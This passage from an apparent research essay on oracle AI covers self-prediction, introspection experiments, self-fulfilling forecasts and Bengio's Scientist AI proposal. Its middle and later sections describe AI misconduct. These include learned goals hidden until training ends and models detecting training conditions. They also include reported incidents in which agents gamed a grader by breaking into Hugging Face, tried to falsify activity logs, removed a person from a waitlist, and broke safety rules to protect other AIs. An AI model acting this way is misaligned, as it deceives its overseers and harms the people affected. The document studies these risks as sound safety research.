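Suppose that p is a Bayesian learner like the one in the toy example, and that this contrary world is one of its hypotheses, with starting probability w. That hypothesis predicts every bit correctly, so by the same reasoning as in Solomonoff's guarantee, p's total surprise can never exceed log₂(1/w). If w is one in a million, the limit is slightly under 20 bits. But after 20 steps in the contrary world, p's total surprise is at least 20 bits, which is a contradiction. A smaller w only delays the contradiction, so w must be zero.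 However rich p's hypothesis class is, it leaves out the world that always contradicts p. A designer could build a larger learner that includes this world, but that learner would have a contrary world of its own.

Solomonoff induction includes every program among its hypotheses, so it can learn the contrary world of any computable predictor, in which the next bit is always the one to which the predictor assigns lower probability. Its own contrary world is not among those hypotheses, because no program produces that sequence. If a program of length ℓ did, Solomonoff induction's total surprise would never exceed ℓ bits, but in this world it grows by at least one bit per step. No program can compute Solomonoff induction's predictions exactly either, because a few more lines would make that program produce the contrary world.

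The ideal learner does contain itself in one sense. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that Solomonoff's mixture, M, belongs to its own hypothesis class once the class includes programs that use randomness. The computer in M's definition, which runs coin tosses as its program, is such a hypothesis. But it only generates data that follow M's probabilities. It never computes the probabilities themselves, which are what a screen would show and a reader would react to. For a similar reason, AIXI has no exact hypothesis about a world that contains another AIXI.

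These results support the case for a harmless learner less than they may seem to. A commenter told Byrnes that Solomonoff induction can't be aware of itself, because it is uncomputable and all its hypotheses are computable. Byrnes answered that this misses the point, because things with a sense of self don't generally simulate themselves. People can't simulate their own brains, but most can predict that they will be irritable if they skip lunch. The hospital's predictor could represent itself as a server whose forecasts are usually right to within half an hour, which would be enough for most purposes.

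### Reflective oracles

The predictor fails in the contrary world because it must first give a probability, and the world's response to that probability is then certain. Reflective oracles, which came up in the argument over the malign prior, avoid this problem by answering some questions at random. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced them.

In the game Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that play to win, with unlimited computing power and access to each other's source code. If the first is going to show heads, the second can work this out and show tails. But the first can work that out too and switch to tails, so the second should show heads. Whichever definite choices they make, one player loses, and so must have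 predicted the other wrongly. Giving them a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will finish, doesn't help, because the device cannot in general predict programs that use it.

A reflective oracle is also an imaginary device, not a kind of AI. It takes a program and a number p, and the program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the program's chance of outputting 1 is above p and no if it is below p. If the chance is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

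That last rule handles programs written to contradict the device. Suppose a program queries the device on whether its own chance of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong, because the program would always output 0, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always output 1. But if the device answers by tossing a fair coin, the program's chance of outputting 1 is exactly 1/2, and the rules allow a random answer in that case. If the program uses a threshold of 0.7 instead, the device has to answer yes 30% of the time, so that the program outputs 1 the other 70%. A program can also estimate a probability by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in, and ten queries narrow that range to about a thousandth.

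Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a device with these properties exists for all such programs at once. They also prove that agents who use it to choose their best actions play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. For example, in Matching Pennies, each player shows heads half the time. The proof doesn't show how to build the device, and no computer could run it exactly. A program can approach the version in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), in that the program's answers eventually settle, though in general nobody can tell when they have.

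### A predictor that is part of its own world

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies this approach to a learner that predicts itself. AIXI's hypotheses describe an environment, and the agent's own actions enter them from outside. Here, each hypothesis describes a whole universe with the agent in it, and one mixture of hypotheses, ρ, predicts everything that happens. Given the history h, the mixture supplies two kinds of probability:

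- ρ(a | h), the probability that the agent will take action a. This is its *self-model*.
- ρ(e | h, a), the probability that percept e will follow that action.

These predictions become accurate if the true universe has any nonzero weight in the mixture. That condition is hard to meet because the agent's behaviour depends on the mixture. If the hypotheses omit the agent's way of acting and a designer adds it, the mixture changes. The agent's best way of acting may then change too, and the hypotheses may not include the new one.

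The solution is another imaginary device, which answers queries about ρ. A program can use it to check whether the probability ρ gives to the next bit being 1 is above some number. The mixture ρ is an average over all the programs that can consult the device, with a limit on how many queries they make before each bit of output. Although this definition is circular, there is a proof that at least one consistent ρ exists, and that its predictions converge to the truth in any universe that one of these programs generates. Some of those universes contain agents that plan using ρ. Because of the query limit, these agents can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. They must also all start from the same prior, and it is unclear whether more than one ρ is consistent. Like reflective oracles, ρ is far beyond what a computer can calculate.

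Self-reference doesn't by itself stop an idealised general predictor from accurately predicting a world that contains it. Defenders of oracle AI therefore can't rely on a logical barrier to stop the predictor from modelling itself. The theory also suggests another reason a self-model would be useful. Machines of the same design tend to behave alike, so a predictor can treat its own behaviour as evidence about the others. If 1,000 hospitals ran the same forecasting program, a copy that had identified itself as one of them could infer a lot about the other 999 forecasts from its own.

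But the equations also separate self-prediction from choice. Turning ρ into an agent requires replacing the self-model with a policy and searching for the policy that leads to the highest expected reward. Without that search, ρ forecasts the agent's actions the same way it forecasts the weather. So, in theory, a system can have an accurate self-model without choosing anything.

### Designs that leave the self out

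Designers who want a predictor with no self-model will have to build it that way deliberately. Byrnes's self-unaware oracle would take in data, perhaps the whole internet, and learn to predict any part of it from the rest. A simple program would then search the learned model for, say, the most probable scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer within ten years. The operators would read the scenario and test the treatment themselves. Byrnes thinks such an oracle could even help improve its own design, as long as the operators describe the oracle in the third person, like any other machine.

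Byrnes first thought that self-unawareness would be easy to get. Any program that deterministically computes an output from an input seemed to qualify, because a calculation has the same result wherever it runs. A commenter objected that an ordinary reward-seeking agent can also be a deterministic program, and Byrnes later marked his claim as wrong. He also withdrew his statement that Solomonoff induction is obviously self-unaware. The induction formula contains no self, but it selects a program that predicts well, and that program might contain one. The same applies to neural networks, where developers understand the training procedure much better than the network it produces.

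The same commenter thought that a self-unaware oracle would probably avoid the dangers of agency, but saw no way to tell in advance whether a system would be self-unaware. Byrnes had hoped for a formal proof. Programmers would label some variables as part of the world model and others as self-knowledge, and the software would keep the two apart. This might work for variables that programmers write, though Byrnes warned that accidents of timing in the computer could leak information between the two. It is much less promising for a large network, which stores what it has learned in billions of unlabelled numbers. Controlling what the network receives doesn't reveal what it has inferred.

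Byrnes has also described a *non-consequentialist* oracle, which may know what it is but doesn't consider the effects of its answers. Given a question, it searches its world model for a fixed number of steps and reports its best guess. He argues that it could never deceive or manipulate anyone, since both require a model of what one's words will do. Ruling out this kind of reasoning addresses the danger more directly than ruling out self-knowledge, and it is a weaker requirement. But the oracle would give poor answers when the truth depends on the answer. If asked for tonight's waiting time, it would ignore the patients who leave after seeing its forecast. Byrnes says that how to build one is an open question, and checking a trained network for this property looks as hard as checking it for self-unawareness.

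### Experiments on self-knowledge in language models

Researchers have begun to test how much language models can report about themselves. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own answers and a second model to predict the first one's answers. The first model was generally more accurate, which suggests that it had some access to itself that the second lacked. Like most early work, the study compared the models' behaviour and did not examine their internal workings.

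In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could notice changes to their own activations, the numbers that a model's layers pass along. He recorded a model's activations while it read text in capital letters, then subtracted its activations for an ordinary text to get a pattern that stood for "all caps". He told the model that someone might inject thoughts, asked whether it noticed any, and added the pattern to its activations during this otherwise unrelated conversation. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting at the start of its reply, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

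Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. In another experiment, he inserted the word "bread" at the start of the model's reply. When asked about it afterwards, the model called the word an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations from before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. It apparently used its earlier internal state to judge whether the word was its own.

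Lindsey requires a model's report about its own state to be accurate and to depend on that state, without relying on the model's own earlier text. He also requires the model to have registered the state internally before describing it, but his experiments give only indirect evidence that this happens. These conditions exclude a lot of apparent self-knowledge. A model that calls itself a transformer is right, but it may only be repeating what its developers taught it. Even in the successful trials, Lindsey could verify only that the model had noticed an injected concept and named it correctly. Other details, such as a description of the thought as "overly intense", may be invented.

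In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the same ability in models with public weights. The models detected injected patterns at moderate rates and never reported one when there was none, across many prompts and dialogue formats. The researchers found evidence against the explanation that some patterns simply push a model towards saying yes, and they traced detection to a circuit largely separate from the later layers that name the injected concept.

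Their most important finding for the oracle debate is that base models lack this circuit. A base model is a network trained only to predict text, before further training turns it into an assistant. It is the closest thing in common use to the learner in the thread. So learning to predict a huge amount of human writing did not produce this form of self-monitoring, but later training did. One guess is that most of the text existed before the model did, so monitoring its own states would hardly have improved its predictions. Later training often uses the model's own answers, where such monitoring could be useful.

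A model's failure to report information is also weak evidence that the model lacks it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) repeated the injection test on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a public model. When the model was asked whether someone had injected a concept, its most likely answer was always "no", but the probabilities of its answers shifted when there had been an injection. Better prompts greatly improved its reports.

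None of these experiments tests whether a model can tell which machine in the world it is, or whether it chooses answers for their effects. Recognising itself in a hospital's inventory is a different skill from noticing a foreign pattern in its activations. The result for base models also depends on their training data. Newer base models learn from internet text that includes many answers by earlier models and many articles about them, so their data increasingly contain the kind of loop that would make a self-model useful for prediction.

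## Predictions that change what they predict

The hospital's forecast changes the waiting time only slightly, because only a few patients leave when they see it. A forecast that a bank will fail can have a much larger effect. Banks lend out most of their customers' money, so a bank can fail simply because enough customers expect it to and ask for their savings at once.

Suppose a regulator has an oracle that publishes the probability p that a certain bank will fail this month. If p is below 0.3, the customers stay calm, and the bank's actual chance of failing is 0.1. If p is above 0.6, they rush to withdraw their money, and the chance is 0.9. Between those values the chance rises in a straight line:

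f(p) = 0.1 + (8/3) × (p − 0.3), for p from 0.3 to 0.6.

An announcement of 50% would make the chance of failure about 63%, so the forecast would be wrong as soon as people had read it. A *fixed point* is an announced probability that is still correct after people react to it, so f(p) = p. This bank has three, at 10%, 42% and 90%. The middle one is unstable. An announcement of 43% would produce a chance of nearly 45%, and an oracle that kept correcting its forecast would end up at 90%, or at 10% if it started from 41%.

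The example simplifies one in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), where a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that correct public predictions of social events were impossible. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, answered with a theorem about continuous functions. An unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal somewhere, and each meeting point is a fixed point. So if a small change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump, at least one correct announcement exists, and there may be several.

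### Equally accurate forecasts with opposite results

A common way to score a forecast is by its squared error, counting a failure as 1 and survival as 0. If the oracle announces p, its expected squared error is

(p − f(p))² + f(p) × (1 − f(p)).

The first term measures how far the announcement is from the true chance. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest when the chance is 50%. At a fixed point the first term is zero. The expected error is therefore 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 whether the oracle announces 10% or 90%, which is lower than for any other announcement.

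An oracle that is as accurate as possible will thus announce one of these two numbers. Both are equally accurate, so something else in its design has to break the tie, perhaps just the order in which it considers possible answers. The bank will probably survive after one announcement and fail after the other. This accident of design therefore helps determine whether thousands of people lose access to their savings, even though nobody gave the oracle a goal that involves banks.

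The exact tie depends on the numbers chosen. If a panic made failure 95% likely instead of 90%, the expected error of predicting the run would fall to 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. A system selected for low error would then predict the run, because a bank that is almost certain to fail is easier to predict than one that will probably survive. If calm customers made failure only 2% likely, the same system would predict that low risk, which would help keep the bank open. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that an oracle maximising its score never picks a fixed point that lies between others, such as 0.42, because the scoring favours the extremes.

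The oracle's track record would not reveal the problem. An oracle is *calibrated* if, for example, events to which it gives a 90% chance happen 90% of the time. An oracle that caused a run on every such bank by announcing 90% would be perfectly calibrated. So would one that always announced 42%, although its expected error of 0.24 is close to the worst any announcement can produce here. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can meet a very strict standard of calibration, measured on the outcomes its predictions have influenced, and still have the highest possible expected loss.

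### When training rewards influence

Whether a machine learns to exploit its influence depends on its training. If developers train it on bank records from before it existed, its forecasts can't change the outcomes in those records, so it can only lower its error by predicting better. The same holds for new forecasts if the developers keep them sealed until the outcome is known. Training can reward influence only if people see the predictions before the developers score them.

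However, publishing first does not always reward influence. In the most common kind of training, developers compare a forecast with what happened and adjust the network in the direction that would have reduced the error on that outcome. This treats the outcome as if the forecast had not affected it. On average, the adjustment moves the announcement from p towards f(p), so an oracle that started at 50% would drift up to 90%, and one that started at 35% would drift down to 10%. The starting point determines which fixed point the oracle reaches, even if the other one scores better.

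Other methods try out whole announcements and compare their scores. Oesterheld and colleagues mention policy gradients and Q-learning, two standard methods of learning by trial and error, as well as automated searches over training settings. Suppose a bank fails 95% of the time in a panic. If such a method announced a 10% chance of failure in some months and 95% in others, the 95% announcements would cause runs and receive better scores.

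In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this on programs so simple that the intended behaviour was obvious. In one test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts above 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. The program can therefore reduce its later error by making a larger error now. In another test, a program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its immediate reward by half a point and raises its reward on the next turn by a full point. The researchers set it to count only the immediate reward, so it should never learn to cooperate.

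With ordinary training, the programs almost always behaved as intended. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often sacrificed present performance for an easier future. The measure of performance hadn't changed, but copies that happened to have made their own future easier scored higher at the next comparison, so they spread. Q-learning failed to behave as intended even without a population. In three of five runs, the program still cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so it tended to be cooperating when it collected the reward for having cooperated before.

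Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Showing a user an article increased that user's interest in the topic, and how often users came back depended on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Among equally accurate recommenders, those trained this way caused more change only when accuracy exceeded 60%, which suggests that weaker learners couldn't exploit the opportunity to change their users.

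As a remedy, the researchers rotated the programs through separate copies of the environment, so that each program's investment benefited a different program. This nearly eliminated the problem in the two simple tests, although programs in some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the news simulation.

The researchers built the opportunity for influence into all three environments, so the results are weak evidence of how often real systems would find one. But they show that developers can make a harmless predictor seek influence just by adding a tuning step, without changing what they score. A company that compares several versions of a published forecast and keeps the most accurate one has added such a step. The case for safety in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) relies partly on consequence-invariant training, which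 would rule this out by never letting the effects of deployed predictions influence which predictor the developers select.

### Why scoring rules stop rewarding honesty

A *scoring rule* assigns points to a forecast based on the outcome. It is *proper* if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and *strictly proper* if any other report gives a lower expected score. Negative squared error is strictly proper, and so is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Developers use the logarithmic rule to train language models. Strictly proper rules seem ideal for training an honest oracle.

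But the guarantee has a condition. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most work on scoring rules assumes that forecasts don't affect the outcome, and a paper by McCarthy stated the assumption openly in 1956. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues began the systematic study of what happens in machine learning without it, under the name *performative prediction*. They distinguish two kinds of solution. Write S(p, q) for the expected score of announcing p when the true chance is q. An announcement is

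- *performatively optimal* if it maximises S(p, f(p)), so that the forecaster takes credit for changing the outcome;
- *performatively stable* if it gets the best score against the outcome it has itself produced, with that outcome held fixed.

With a strictly proper rule, the stable announcements are exactly the fixed points, but the optimal announcements usually aren't fixed points. Suppose a second bank has steadier customers, and its chance of failure is 0.225 plus a quarter of the announced probability. The only fixed point is 0.3, so announcing 30% is honest, with an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the oracle announces 20% instead, the true chance becomes 27.5% and the expected error falls to 0.205. The oracle scores better by understating the risk by 7.5 percentage points, because its optimistic forecast makes the bank safer and hence more predictable.

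For squared error, the size of the slant follows a simple formula. If the best-scoring announcement is neither 0 nor 1, then

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 1/2),

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction, here 1/4. The oracle shades its forecast away from 50%, by more when readers react more strongly. The first bank is an exception because its reaction is flat around 10% and 90%. A slight slant there would not change what the customers do, so the oracle would gain nothing from it.

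Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such exceptions are rare. For a reaction picked at random from a broad family of smooth ones, the probability is zero that any announcement strictly between the extremes is both a fixed point and the best-scoring one. They also simulated 948 random reactions for questions with five possible outcomes. The Euclidean distance between the announced and true probabilities averaged 0.10.

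For questions with two outcomes, a different scoring rule can help. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs a simple class of rules that don't reward manipulation in his model. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a proper rule can make the slant arbitrarily small if there is a known limit on how strongly people react. But the rule has to penalise the same mistake very differently at different probabilities. With the exponential rules they use, keeping the error for the second bank within one point means penalising a small mistake near two-thirds about 65 times as heavily as the same mistake near one-half. An AI trained that way might be much worse at forecasting events with even odds. When there are several fixed points, the rule would still favour either the highest or the lowest. They also prove that no proper rule can make the slant arbitrarily small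 when there are three or more outcomes, as there would be if the bank could fail, survive or merge with a rival.

This makes the problem hard to fix through scoring alone. The more promising remedies change who reads the answer, which answers the oracle may give, or how it picks one.

### An oracle scored only when nobody reads it

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a *counterfactual oracle*. Suppose that without any forecast the bank has an even chance of failing. Each month the oracle writes down a probability. In one month out of 100, say, chosen at random, a machine seals the forecast, waits to see what happens to the bank, and scores the oracle. In all other months the oracle gets no reward, the operators switch it off, and only then do people read its answer. Its reward is

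R = I × S,

where S is a proper score and I is 1 if the machine sealed the answer and 0 if it did not.

This works even for an oracle that has goals, provided its only goal is R and the scoring machine is secure. The oracle never gets a reward in a month when people read its forecast, so it gains nothing from frightening them, reassuring them or persuading them to release it. Its best forecast is 50%, the bank's chance of failure when nobody reads the forecast.

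Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a forecast, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company due to earn 6 earned 7.8 if the network forecast 6. The network's error fell to zero on sealed forecasts but not on published ones, because it had learned to predict what profits would be if nobody read the forecast. A published forecast of 10.5 for that company would have come true, but the training did not reward the network for finding it.

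The bank's regulator would have the same difficulty. Publishing the 50% forecast would raise the chance of failure to 63%, so the forecast would be 13 points too low in every month when anyone could use it. Heitzig objects that the question rests on a false premise, because a person who has read the answer knows that they are not in the world it describes. The defect is serious for bank runs, elections and share prices, but it hardly matters for earthquakes.

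Another drawback is that the oracle learns only from sealed forecasts, so in this example it would take more than eight years on average to get one new data point about the bank. The regulator also has to do without a forecast in the months when it is sealed, however urgent the question. And a machine must be able to check the answer without help. If a hospital wants to know whether a treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment whenever the machine seals the oracle's answer.

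The design also fails if people respond to a sealed answer by asking again. Rubi and Johannes, in a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, point out that operators would be tempted to do this, perhaps in different words. The oracle could then expect people to act on an answer much like its own. Two independent oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose two regulators each have an oracle that assumes people will read the other oracle's forecast but not its own. If one oracle announces 50%, the other should announce 63%, and the first should then announce 90%. The pair would have reached a fixed point even though each oracle was correctly ignoring its own influence.

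### An oracle with a short list of answers

The *low-bandwidth oracle*, which Armstrong and O'Rourke propose in the same paper, can only choose from a list of answers that its operators consider safe. In the extreme case the list is just "yes" and "no". People do read the answer and act on it, and the oracle gets its reward afterwards. It is safe in that no answer on the list could persuade anyone to release the oracle. The operators must reward each answer separately, because an oracle that cared about its total reward could spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking answers.

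This protects the operators from manipulative text, but it doesn't protect the bank. If the list were 10%, 50% and 90%, the oracle would still have a tie between 10% and 90%. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this kind of question, where naming an unlikely possibility can make it likely. They recommend questions whose best answer is still the best after the oracle gives it. The bank question fails this test because 50% is the best answer if the oracle says nothing, but the worst of the three if the oracle gives it.

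Limiting the length of messages makes the oracle less useful. If operators trust messages of up to five bits, the oracle can choose among only 32 answers, which is enough to pick a research project from a list but far too few to describe a new drug. Splitting a ten-bit answer between two oracles would allow 1,024 possibilities, but the combined message might be dangerous even if each half is safe. The operators could avoid this by checking and rewarding the first half before asking for the second, but half an answer is often impossible to check.

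A short list has one advantage over the counterfactual design, which is that the operators can reward answers according to how they judge the results. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the project the oracle picks and another chosen at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its pick turned out. However, this makes the oracle an agent that chooses answers for their effects, and only the shortness of the list limits it.

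### An oracle that reports a range

Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence people, since people consult an oracle to act on its answers. He worries that when several answers would be correct, a capable system could choose among them to bring about outcomes it favours. His oracle therefore uses a rule fixed in advance to determine which set of probabilities it reports.

A set is self-consistent in his strong sense if it contains exactly the probabilities that can result when people act on the whole set, or any part of it, as the answer. A report of "50% to 90%" should stay true even if a customer behaves as if the oracle had announced 70%. Many sets can meet this condition, and the rule is to report the smallest. A smallest one always exists, by a theorem of Knaster and Tarski, because enlarging a set can only add to the ways people might read it and hence to the possible results. The smallest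 set always contains the *baseline*, the probability of the event if the oracle gives no answer.

If the oracle may report only unbroken ranges, there is a simple recipe that works under two conditions. First, the reaction to single numbers must be continuous and never fall as the announced probability rises, which is true of the bank's reaction. Second, a range must not provoke a reaction outside the span of reactions to the individual numbers in it. The bank example specifies only how customers react to single numbers, so this second condition has to be an extra assumption. It might well be false. Customers who would stay calm at any single figure between 10% and 29% might panic if they heard the whole range, because vagueness worries them.

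Under that assumption, the oracle can start from the baseline and apply f repeatedly until the number settles. The sequence is 0.5, 0.633, 0.9, 0.9 and so on, so the oracle reports a range of 50% to 90%. Whatever part of the range the customers act on, the bank's chance of failing will be between 63% and 90%, which falls within the reported range, so the report will be correct.

This announcement will also probably cause the bank to fail, although announcing 10% would have been just as correct and would probably have saved it. Heitzig considers this indifference to outcomes the purpose of the rule. The range is also 40 points wide. He offers a variant that covers every fixed point, but for the bank it would report 10% to 90%, which would give the regulator almost no information.

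The rule also leaves some room for influence. With a baseline of 41%, the sequence would fall to 10% and the oracle would report 10% to 41%. With a baseline of 43%, it would report 43% to 90%. A two-point error in estimating the baseline could therefore determine whether the bank survives, and the predictor supplies that estimate. The rule works as intended only if training gives the predictor no reason to bias its estimates. Even then, accurate estimates would be hard to get, because the oracle has to predict how people would react to many reports it never makes. Heitzig lists this as an open problem.

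### Answers that training never rewarded

Training on sealed forecasts and historical data doesn't reward self-fulfilling answers, but a capable predictor could still work them out. Economics textbooks usually cover bank runs, so a predictor that has learned from them could infer all three of the bank's fixed points the first time anyone asked, even if none of its forecasts had ever influenced anything.

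The training data don't determine what the oracle would then announce. Imagine three oracles that are equally accurate on a century of bank records from before oracles existed. The first has learned to predict a world without its own forecast, and announces 50%. The second predicts as if the customers had read a 50% forecast from some simpler program, and announces 63%. The third accounts for the effect of its own announcement, and announces 10% or 90%. Rubi and Johannes describe several such possibilities and conclude that it is unclear which kind of oracle the usual training would produce.

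The third oracle is not necessarily dangerous, because an oracle can foresee the effect of an answer without choosing the answer for that effect. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an AI that adjusts its forecast to match its model of the world, while the model updates to account for the forecast. It can settle only at a fixed point, where forecast and model agree, and which one it reaches depends on where it began. The worrying case is an oracle that has learned to give whatever answer will get the lowest error. Historical data can't be used to distinguish it from an oracle that predicts honestly.

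Developers could test whether an oracle chooses outcomes for their predictability by changing which outcome is easier to predict. They might ask about one bank that has a 10% chance of failing if customers stay calm and 95% if they panic, and another with chances of 5% and 90%. An oracle that always works upwards or downwards from the same baseline should expect panic at both banks or calm at both. If it announces 95% for the first bank and 5% for the second, it is probably choosing outcomes for their predictability. Passing the test would be weaker evidence that it isn't, because the oracle might treat a hypothetical bank differently from a real one.

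For safety, Rubi and Johannes would prefer an oracle that ignores how its predictions affect the world. They think many training methods may at least produce oracles that consider each forecast separately, and so wouldn't sacrifice one forecast to make later ones easier. But they think an oracle that ignores all its effects is unlikely to arise by default, and they knew of no training method that would make one more likely.

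## Training a predictor that has no stake in its answers

Developers can train an oracle only for accuracy on old data and still get a dishonest one. Training controls how well a network scores but not how it produces that score, which could include pursuing a goal.

### Goals that nobody chose

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, describes how this could happen. Training searches through possible settings of a network for one that scores well. On varied tasks, a good setting may make the network run its own search, comparing possible outputs by some internal standard and producing the best. The developers chose the standard used in training but not the network's internal one, and the two standards only have to agree on the training examples.

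Suppose developers train a cleaning robot to return to its charging dock, and the dock in every training home has a blue light. The robot might learn to plan routes to blue lights rather than to the dock. In a home where the only blue light is in an aquarium, it would then plan a route to the aquarium just as skilfully.

Hubinger and his co-authors worried most about a network whose internal goal extends beyond training and whose world model includes the fact that it is in training. A low score would lead the developers to change the network, including its goal, so the best way to serve that goal would be to score well until training ended.

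A network like that would need some way to tell training from ordinary use. One possible clue is dropout, a technique in which developers switch off part of a network's activations during training. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025, has tested whether Llama, Olmo and Qwen models can detect it. While the models processed one particular sentence, the researchers either applied dropout to the activations or added random noise. According to LawZero, all the models could easily tell which sentence the researchers had disturbed, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples in the prompt to distinguish dropout from noise, though this doesn't show that any model uses dropout to recognize training.

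There is more evidence about goals in systems that act. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe several recent incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a shortcut to the answers, then broke into the company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated grader worked and make their results look legitimate, although the grader never made the check they were trying to pass. About 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tested a way to make the activity log show a different command from the one they ran. In a more ordinary case, a man asked an agent whether it could move him up a gym's waiting list, and it removed the person at the front.

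These agents pursued goals people had given them, though by means nobody wanted, so they are only indirect evidence that training creates new goals. Lu and Bengio also mention models that break safety rules to protect other AIs, which serves no user's purpose and better fits the worry. They suggest that models may pick up such drives by learning to continue human writing. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio blamed both main stages of current training, first imitating human text and then learning to please people. Since today's leading models have been through both stages, we can learn little from their behaviour about how often prediction alone would produce a goal.

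### Recording who said what

Scientist AI is Bengio's attempt to remove both influences. He and his colleagues proposed it in 2025. The system is meant to understand the world without preferring any outcome. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, compares it to gravity, which pulls an apple down the same way no matter who is underneath. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives the mathematical argument for the proposal, which LawZero calls a formal safety case and announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

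The first step is to convert each record in the training data into either a *factual observation* or a *communication act*, a process called *epistemic contextualization* in the safety case. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. Anything that isn't clearly a factual observation is treated as a communication act. For example, "Hello!" becomes "Yoshua said 'Hello!'", which, unlike the greeting alone, is either true or false.

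Suppose a company's website says, "Our new heater is safe." The record would read, "On 3 March 2026, the company stated on its website that its new heater is safe." That record is true even if the heater is a fire hazard. "The heater is safe" is a separate statement, and the data don't specify whether it is true. The safety case calls such a statement *latent*.

Suppose 90% of comparable heaters are safe, and companies advertise 99% of the safe ones and 90% of the unsafe ones as safe. A company's claim that its heater is safe then raises the probability that it is safe only from 90% to 91%. If a laboratory later reports that two of the heaters caught fire, and such a report is 50 times as likely if the heater is unsafe, the probability falls to about 17%. But the chance that the company's next brochure will describe the heater as safe is still about 91%. A network that learns to continue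 the company's writing only has to estimate the chance that the brochure makes this claim. With converted data, an operator can ask for either probability.

No record states as a fact whether the heater is safe, so it isn't obvious why the network would learn to answer that question. The safety case therefore requires the network to consider "x is true" as a possible explanation whenever somebody has claimed x. A single fact about the heater can help explain the laboratory's report, a fire brigade's log and customer complaints. Separate explanations for each text would be longer in total, so a learner that favours short explanations should come to rely on the fact.

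This assumption seems reasonable for heaters, because people can measure whether they catch fire. It is weaker on subjects where most writers repeat the same mistake and nobody has measured anything. On those subjects, "what educated people believe" might explain the texts about as well as the truth does, and the network could learn to report the belief when someone asks for the fact. The safety case suggests looking for such errors by checking whether answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictory claims. On moral questions, the data would record, for example, that a certain person called torture wrong. Everyone can accept that as a fact about that person, but the safety case does not guarantee that the network would find the moral truth.

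The safety case specifies what the converted records must look like but gives no complete algorithm for producing them from raw text. Its guarantees also wouldn't apply if developers started from an existing language model, because that model would already have learned from unconverted text.

### The Predictor and the Explainer

The design centres on a network called the *Predictor*, written Q. Given a statement y and some conditions x, it outputs Q(y | x), a probability that y is true if x holds. It keeps no memory between questions, which makes a plan spanning many answers harder to carry out.

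Developers would train it to match a posterior. They start from a prior P₀ over causal models, which are programs that specify what the truth of each statement depends on and how. Shorter programs get exponentially more weight. Updating on the data Dₙ gives the posterior

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

The training loss J is zero only if Q agrees with Pₙ on every question, and positive otherwise. The safety case treats the posterior Pₙ as a standard of honesty because its answer to a question is its probability, with no policy about what to report.

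The programs can be of any length, so Scientist AI has a hypothesis class as rich as Solomonoff induction's. A computer can't calculate the exact posterior in either case. Bengio responds to the LessWrong dilemma as the thread's defender does, by trying to make a large class safe.

The *Explainer*, a second trained component, makes an approximation possible by proposing a few latent statements that are relevant to a question. If someone asks whether the regulator will recall the heater this year, it might propose "the heater is unsafe". The Predictor gives that statement a probability of 83%. If it also gives a recall a probability of 60% for an unsafe heater and 2% for a safe one, the answer is

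0.83 × 0.60 + 0.17 × 0.02 ≈ 0.50.

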